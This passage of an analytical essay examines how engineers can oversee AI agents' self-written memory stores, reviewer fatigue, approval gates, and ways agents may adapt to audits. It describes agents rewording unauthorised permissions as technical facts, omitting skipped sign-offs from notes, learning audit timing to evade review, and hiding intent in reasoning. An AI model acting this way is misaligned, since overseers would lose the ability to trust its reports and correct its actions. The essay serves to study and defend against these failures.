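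*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI projects, where human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, including on changes with no trace of AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. These findings are correlations, and the second paper's interviews suggest that overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

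### Ten thousand entries a day

An invented example shows how much human work would remain if an automated reader checked every entry first. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each write ten memory entries a day. Of these 10,000 entries, 10 matter, for example because they widen an agent's authority without permission. The reader catches 90% of the important entries and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

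important entries flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

A person then has to read the 209 flagged entries, which takes about 7 hours at two minutes each. Reading all 10,000 would take 333 hours, so the automated reader cuts the daily work to about one full-time job. But only about one flagged entry in 23 matters, and one important entry a day, or 365 a year, gets through without any person seeing it.

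False alarms take up nearly all of the person's time. If the reader wrongly flagged 0.2% of routine entries instead of 2%, the person would have only 29 entries to read and could finish in an hour.

The calculation also assumes that the person is as careful with the last entry as with the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if that isn't so. In his simulation a reviewer recognises every dangerous item until the number reviewed, *ℓ*, reaches a capacity *C*. After that the chance of recognising one falls by two percentage points with each further item, to a minimum of 20%:

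*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum after 65 items. If the 209 flagged entries arrive in random order, one person has an average chance of about 37% of catching each important entry, and so would catch about three of the nine. Four people with 52 entries each would catch nearly eight. Putting the most suspicious entries first would also help, because reviewers would see them while still alert.

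Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents and found that reviewing only some of the actions could be safer than reviewing all of them. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. He also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that sent most harmless actions for review. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people.

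The company would also struggle to tell whether its automated reader catches 90%. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) scores a memory gate by the share of stored entries that are false and the share of correct entries that the gate admits. Both measures look excellent when bad entries are rare. If the ten important entries were the only false ones, a gate that admitted everything would leave a store that is 99.9% correct and would score 100% for admitting correct entries.

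Checking a random sample of the unflagged entries wouldn't help much either. On a typical day, one of the 9,791 unflagged entries is important, so a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it. The company would do better to write some false self-beliefs and give them to the reader while keeping them out of every agent's memory. If the reader caught 45 out of 50, a 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 78% to 97%. The planted sentences would have to resemble the ones agents write, or the test would overstate that rate.

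### How well models review memories

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) provides some of the few measurements of automated review for memory. It starts from the premise that repetition isn't independent evidence. If five agents report the same thing, all five may have copied it from one outdated note. Similarly, a single agent might write "I am reliable" in ten daily notes because it read the sentence each morning.

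The GovMem system groups reports that share a source, a prompt or a tool, looks for counterevidence, and checks how widely the claim applies. It then accepts the entry, rejects it or sends it to a person. The researchers compared it with other methods on 120 proposed memories from their own project, each with a human verdict on whether it was safe to store. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

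| Method | Accepted automatically | Sent to a person | Unsafe entries among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 120 | 0 | 53 (44%) |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 45 | 7 (10%) |
| Send every entry without independent evidence to a person | 61 | 59 | 2 (3%) |
| GovMem | 31 | 83 | 1 (3%) |

GPT-5.5 removed most of the unsafe entries and left 45 for a person to read. GovMem was safer but sent people almost twice as many. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule did nearly as well as GovMem with less human work. The difference between one unsafe entry and two is far too small to rank GovMem against the simple rule.

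Even the GPT-5.5 judge sent 37.5% of the entries to a person. At that rate, the company with 10,000 entries a day would need 125 hours of human review a day instead of 7. Unsafe entries were far more common in this sample than in the invented example, so the share sent to a person could be much lower in practice, but the example's 2% may be optimistic.

A harder test used records from two public coding agents. The researchers selected 133 proposed memories, including 11 that an automated check had approved and many that already looked suspicious. Two people separately decided whether to accept each memory, reject it, or mark it for further review. They agreed on 78 of the 133 (58.6%), only slightly more than chance would produce given how often each person used the three verdicts. Most of their disagreements were over whether to reject a memory or review it further, and they never both accepted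 the same one. After settling their differences, they rejected 114 memories, marked 19 for further review, and accepted none.

The rejected entries included all 11 that had passed the automated check. The check had usually accepted something routine as proof, such as standard output from a testing tool or the agent's own account of its debugging. This shows that a second opinion from a model is of little use if the model accepts the agent's account as evidence. The result isn't an estimate of how often automated checks fail, because the researchers chose these entries for their difficulty.

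The entries in both tests were mostly claims about software projects, and the researchers did not measure whether accepting a bad one changed what an agent did later. No reviewer in either test had to judge an entry that gave the agent permission to do something, such as "I need not ask". A model might recognise a permission more easily than a subtle technical error, or it might miss one that was worded as a technical fact.

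### Rules for which beliefs to hold

Since careful review is scarce, an obvious response is to reserve it for the beliefs that could do the most harm. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* recommends this kind of tiered oversight, with stronger approval for changes that are irreversible or affect safety. The furniture company might use these rules:

| Kind of entry | Example | Treatment |
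|---|---|---|
| Routine fact | "The orders table takes forty minutes to copy." | Takes effect at once and goes into the log |
| Claim about past performance | "I have run nine migrations." | Takes effect once software has checked it against the database's log |
| New restriction on the agent | "I ask before deleting a column." | Takes effect at once, and an engineer reads it within a week |
| Authority, role or values | "Migrations no longer need sign-off." | Waits until an engineer approves it |
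| Deletion of a restriction | Removing "I ask before every migration." | Waits until an engineer approves it |

Restrictions can take effect immediately because a mistaken one usually wastes time and seldom causes data loss. They still need to be checked later, since overly cautious beliefs tend to persist.

Sorting the entries is the hard part, because a permission can look like a routine fact, as the line about fresh backups did. The company has to work out whether the agent would act more independently after reading an entry, which may require testing the agent with and without it. The agent shouldn't sort its own entries, because if it misjudges its authority, it could file a permission as a fact. If the company isn't sure how to classify an entry, the entry shouldn't take effect until it has been approved.

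People may also write poor rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who set rules in advance with people who approved an agent's actions one at a time. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent was supposed to do). Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and the 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 40 points. The study tested decisions about actions rather than memories, but the result is a reason to test rules on past entries before relying on them.

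The engineer needs to be able to edit the entries that reach her, as well as approve or reject them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that have added options beyond approval and rejection. Amazon Web Services, for instance, offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second mode in which a person can change the details first. If the engineer could edit entries this way, she could replace the migration sentence with an accurate count of the nine migrations instead of losing the information by rejecting it.

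The reviewer should see the old and new text, the relevant records including the failure, any earlier rejection of the same idea, and the actions the change is likely to affect. The agent's argument for the change should come last. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more often with an AI system's decision when they saw it before making their own.

### What a veto cannot stop

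A gate controls what enters the store, but the agent may act on a conclusion before proposing to store it. In a single session, the maintenance agent could decide that it no longer needs to ask, then run a migration and submit the belief for approval afterwards. The engineer could reject the belief, but too late to protect the customer records.

An agent can propose a rejected belief again, just as it can form a deleted one again, and each proposal gives a tired reviewer another chance to approve it by mistake. If she wrongly approves one in ten such proposals and the agent proposes the belief every week, the chance that it gets through within ten weeks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The software could reduce this risk by recording her rejections and matching new proposals to them by meaning.

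The rejected sentence may also remain outside the store. When an agent proposes a belief, the text stays in the session transcript, and a process such as dreaming reads transcripts to find new insights. Unless the material it reads also includes the engineer's rejection, the process could extract the belief and add it to the next version of the store.

Scripts, scheduled jobs and the model's trained tendencies never go through approval. Among the entries that do, several that look harmless can together grant a permission that none of them grants alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies the same problem with approving actions, since the action itself may not contain the information a reviewer needs.

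A harness that blocks each migration on the live database until an engineer approves it is more dependable than a veto over the agent's beliefs.

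## How agents may adapt to being audited

An engineer who reads the maintenance agent's store depends on the agent to put its beliefs into words she will recognise. Her audits can change those words, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The agent may learn from the entries she rejects. A company that trains the model may reward text that looks acceptable. An operator may keep the agents whose stores read well and retire the others.

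### What an agent can learn from a rejection

Suppose the furniture company adds an approval gate in July, and the agent's session transcripts include the engineer's decisions. By the end of the month the agent has five decisions to reflect on:

| Proposed entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| "I need not ask before small migrations." | Rejected |
| "I can approve my own migrations at weekends." | Rejected |
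| "Engineers always approve my plans, so asking adds little." | Rejected |
| "Adding an empty column takes under a second." | Approved |
| "A migration that works on the test copy is safe on the live database." | Approved |

The engineer approved the last entry because it looked like a technical note. The entry is false, since the live database may contain orders that the test copy lacks.

The lessons "I must ask before every migration" and "The engineer rejects notes about sign-off, so keep notes technical" would fit all five decisions equally well. Because the engineer's feedback was about notes, the agent could easily arrive at the second. In August it might then write "This migration worked on the test copy, so it is safe to run", where in June it would have written "I need not ask". The engineer would find no more permissions in the store, but the agent would go on running migrations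 without asking. A Reflexion agent gets better at a task in much the same way, by noting why an attempt failed and trying something else, though here the failed attempt was an attempt to store a sentence.

If the engineer only writes "rejected", the agent has to guess the reason, as it does with a pass/fail verdict on a task, and is more likely to learn the wrong lesson. She could add a reason: "Nobody at the company has given you this permission, and rewording it won't change that." This directs the agent to its conduct, but it also reveals what she looks for. The dated decision she stored when she corrected the June sentence has the same drawback, because it states the rule but also shows that sign-off is a subject engineers check.

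### When training rewards acceptable text

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads what the agent writes in its memory, the reward might be

*R* = *R*(task) + λ*R*(text)

where λ sets how much the text counts. Suppose λ is 0.5, skipping sign-off saves time and so raises the task score, and the grader marks down any entry that admits to skipping it. With invented scores:

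| What the agent does | Task | Text | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, and writes that it asks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Skips sign-off, and writes that it does | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Skips sign-off, and writes nothing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Training would push the agent to skip sign-off and to leave this out of its notes. If the company dropped the text score, training would still favour skipping, and the company would have to correct that separately. But an agent that skipped sign-off would then earn the same reward whether or not it wrote about skipping, so training would not discourage it from doing so.

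Grading behaviour instead of text also has a limit. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) points out that when training rewards only observed episodes, an agent that always complies earns the same reward as one that complies only when watched.

### Keeping the agents whose stores read well

Selection can have a similar effect even if no agent changes. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 agents habitually skip sign-off, and ten of those 20 have written the habit down. The company reads every agent's store, retires those ten, and replaces them with copies drawn evenly from the remaining 90.

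About 11 of the 100 agents now skip sign-off, so the company is better off than before. But its auditors used to find half of such agents by reading their stores, and now they can't find any. If the auditors take the clean stores as evidence that the agents have stopped skipping sign-off, they will miss all 11.

Operators can make the same kind of selection without retiring anything. An operator might try several reflection prompts and keep the one that produces the most reassuring notes. That prompt may make the agent more careful, or it may make it less specific. The operator can't tell which from the notes alone.

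### DeChant's warning about audit patterns

An agent with episodic memory can also learn about audits. DeChant argued that a model without such memory can have only a limited understanding of its own situation. Memory would let an agent learn whom it works with, what kinds of task it gets, and which of them it does well. Ideally, this would just make it better at its job, but DeChant warned that an agent could also learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits, before or during deployment, and use them to evade the audits. He was thinking mainly of an agent that has bad aims or is directed by a bad actor.

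An agent may also adapt in a milder way. If the engineer reads the store on the first Monday of each month and returns her corrections that afternoon, the agent's records will show the pattern after a few months. The agent might then write itself a rule, "Tidy my notes before the monthly review." This is reasonable housekeeping, but she would always see the store just after the agent had merged its entries and deleted the untidy ones. She could read it on random days, or save a copy every night, to see what it contains during the rest of the month.

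### Goodhart's law for self-descriptions

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that judges its teachers by exam results may get higher marks without educating its pupils any better.

Tallam applies the law to an agent's self-description. Once people monitor some layers of an agent more heavily than others, the monitored layers become "performance surfaces". If a less visible layer offers an easier way to produce the same behaviour, optimisation will tend to shift to that layer, even in a system that is not adversarial. So a self-description that stays the same for a year is poor evidence that the agent has stayed the same. Tallam also cites work by Schneider and colleagues to argue that an agent may have the right self-description, memories and commitments stored without all of them operating together when it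 makes an important decision.

With some more invented figures, the maintenance agent shows how the measure could mislead. Suppose ten of every 100 entries widen its authority, and the engineer recognises nine of the ten when the agent words them plainly. After some months of rejections, the agent words eight of the ten as technical facts, of which she recognises only one in five. The number she finds is then

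2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.4

Her count has fallen from 9 to 3.4, which looks like progress, although the agent writes as many of these entries as before.

Goodhart's law applies only if something depends on the measure. The engineer puts pressure on the text in the store only if she acts on what she finds there, for example by rejecting entries, scoring them in training or choosing which agents to keep.

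### Reading in secret, correcting in the open

The overseer's powers therefore conflict. She can read a copy of the store without leaving any trace the agent can find, but correcting or vetoing a belief changes what the agent later reads, which gives the agent information about her.

Quietly deleting a sentence doesn't fully avoid this. The agent's transcripts and daily notes may still show that it wrote the sentence, which would reveal that someone removed it. The engineer could also delete those traces and enter her replacement as the agent's own work, but the store would then contain a false record of who wrote what.

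DeChant's proposals also support both withholding information from an agent and giving it more. He thought an agent's own history was the easiest information to keep from it, which suggests removing audits from its memory. But he also proposed that users might add records of undesirable actions as warnings, to help an agent recognise when it was starting to do something similar. These warnings work only if the agent can read them, and reading them shows it what its overseers object to.

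Anything the agent writes after the engineer's first correction may partly reflect her feedback, so the copy of the store she saves before that correction is her only clean baseline.

### Evidence from models' written reasoning

The nearest evidence on adaptation comes from chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. Developers use other models to read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that models often stated their intentions openly, with thoughts such as "Let's hack" before subverting a task. It also found that under strong supervision of their reasoning, models can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave. This is good evidence that rewarding acceptable text can make the text less informative, although it concerns reasoning, not memory.

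Developers now try to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, specify that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model.

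The rule has been hard to keep. Graders accidentally read the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during part of their training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this damaged the reasoning as a source of evidence. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that if a company uses an affected model's reasoning to start training its next model, that model could inherit some of the problem. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on reasoning text for the claims in its risk report.

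### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

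The change in models' control over their reasoning was large. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in a March 2026 test, most models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time. One such instruction was to reason through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.2, told to avoid "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

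These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it disguises its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI stressed that its findings about evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and its alignment tests suggested that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught half as much of it.

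The decline also doesn't show that Astra adapted to audits. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps after pretraining that makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve. The finding on reinforcement learning complicates the March study's result that one form of such training cut control by more than a factor of ten.

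*Monitoring Monitorability* lists other possible causes, such as penalties for long reasoning, which encourage a model to compress it. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were also worried about architecture, in particular Astra's looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. An overseer who notices that an agent's notes have become vaguer should check whether the provider has changed the model before concluding that her audits are the cause.

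### How far stored memory is comparable

A model can probably shape its stored memory more easily than its reasoning, because an agent usually saves an entry by writing text and passing it to a tool, much as it writes an answer. In the March tests, the models that struggled to control their reasoning followed instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. OpenAI's rule about graders may not protect memory, because writing to memory is an action, and a grader that can't see the reasoning might still see the action.

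The two kinds of text also serve different purposes. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, which limits how much it can leave out. The maintenance agent doesn't need to write "I need not ask" to run a migration, but it rereads its memory and sometimes acts on it. If it stopped asking because of the permission stored there, then pressure that removes the permission also improves its conduct. Pressure on the text is most misleading when the behaviour comes mainly from something other than the belief, such as the model's training.

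Feedback on reasoning also acts more slowly than feedback on memory entries, because it affects later sessions mainly through training, which changes the model's weights. A rejected memory entry can affect what the agent writes the next day without any change to the weights, even at a company that has never trained a model. So the evidence from reasoning text supports the concern about training fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent would generalise from rejections in its own records.

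### Responses and their costs

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a design she calls silent monitoring, which is meant to keep observation separate from feedback. The monitor collects records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write findings anywhere the agent can read them. The findings go to a human evaluator, who can stop the run.

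Lu proposes this for evaluations, where people may want to see how unsafe behaviour develops in a contained environment, but the findings don't directly correct the agent. The furniture company could let a false permission stand in a test copy of its database and watch what happens, but not with customer records. Lu adds that detailed monitoring takes more computing, storage and human review. An agent may recognise the monitoring anyway, so the controls have to work even if the agent changes its behaviour. The article proposes an architecture but doesn't test it.

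OpenAI's internal monitoring also sends its alerts to people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring, starting with probes that look for patterns in the model's internal activity. When a model reached the live internet during training in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because the probes don't read the agent's words, rewording an entry may have little effect on them. But they require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

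Where the company does need to correct the agent, it can keep the audit results out of memory the agent can read. The engineer would store her rejections, the reasons for them and her test results in a separate database, and exclude those sessions from the transcripts the reflection loop reviews. Software could still block repeats of a rejected proposal, but the agent would not see the explanation, which could have improved its conduct.

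A compromise is to give the agent the rule but withhold the audit finding that led to it. Its instructions would include "Ask the engineer on duty before every migration" but omit "On 15 June we found three entries that implied otherwise by searching for these words." The agent might still infer from the rule's date that something prompted it.

Keeping the store's text out of training removes the reward for writing acceptable entries, but it doesn't stop an agent from learning from rejections or an operator from selecting agents by their notes. It also removes a direct way to make entries more accurate. A customer may be unable to check whether the model's provider is actually keeping the text out of training.

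A complete ban may be stricter than necessary. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad text. The measure is mutual information, which for reasoning *C* and output *Y* is

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, so *I* is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

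The same idea, applied to a reflection store, would reward entries for predicting what the agent later does. If the maintenance agent asks before half of its migrations, a reader who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will ask before a given migration. The entry "I ask before deleting a column but not before adding one" could remove all of that uncertainty. "I take full ownership of the database" removes none if the agent writes it before every migration. But entries can have high mutual information with the agent's actions and still be misleading. An agent that wrote "I will ask" exactly when it wasn't going to would score perfectly, since anyone who knew the pattern could predict its actions. A company that trained on such a measure would still need people to check that the sentences mean what they appear to mean.

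The most direct check on adapted text is to compare the store with action logs that the agent can't change. The agent's notes might never mention skipping sign-off, for example. But if the database's log shows six migrations and the message system shows only two requests for approval, the engineer can see the gap however the agent words its beliefs. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage.

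Logs record what has already happened, though, so a plan to skip sign-off doesn't appear in them until the agent carries it out, and even then they may not show why it acted. A company that stopped reading agents' text would lose a lot, since OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Goodhart's law also applies to logs. If the company judged the agent by how many approval requests it sends, the agent could learn to send a request and start the migration before anyone answers. The engineer should therefore check whether each approval came before the migration began.

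### A harmless test on reflection stores

None of the studies above tests whether auditing a reflection store changes what an agent later writes in it. Tallam's rollback experiment comes closest, because it changed a written self-description and measured behaviour, but it did not include an audit of the agent.

Researchers could run a direct test with a habit that does no harm. Suppose an agent edits recipes for a cookery website and tends to leave the serving size out of short ones. It reflects after every ten recipes and proposes entries about how it works, and a pilot shows that about 60% of its copies eventually propose one that mentions the habit. The researchers would divide the copies into five groups:

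| What the reviewer does | What the agent can read afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reads nothing | Nothing |
| Records entries about the habit in a separate file | Nothing |
| Rejects entries about the habit | "Rejected" |
| Rejects them and gives a reason | "Recipes must include the serving size" |
| Rejects the same number of unrelated entries | "Rejected" |

In later sessions, they would count how many copies still propose an entry about the habit and how many short recipes lack a serving size. They would need to count proposals instead of stored entries because the gate removes rejected entries whether or not the agent has learned anything. If both numbers fall, the agent has learned to include the serving size. If the proposals stop but the habit stays, the audits have made the store less informative. The group with unrelated rejections would show whether rejections of any kind make the agent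 write less about itself.

With about 42 copies in each group, or 210 in all, the researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 30% in the share of copies that mention the habit. They could also ask people to read each store, without knowing which group it came from, and predict which of the next recipes will lack a serving size. Less accurate predictions would show that information had been lost, even if the agent had only reworded its entries.

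The researchers could also use the unaudited copies to test the effect of selection. They would set aside the copies whose stores mention the habit, as an operator might, and see how well people could still predict the behaviour of the rest. To test the effect of training, they would have to train a small model with a grader that reads its entries and compare it with one trained on the finished recipes alone.
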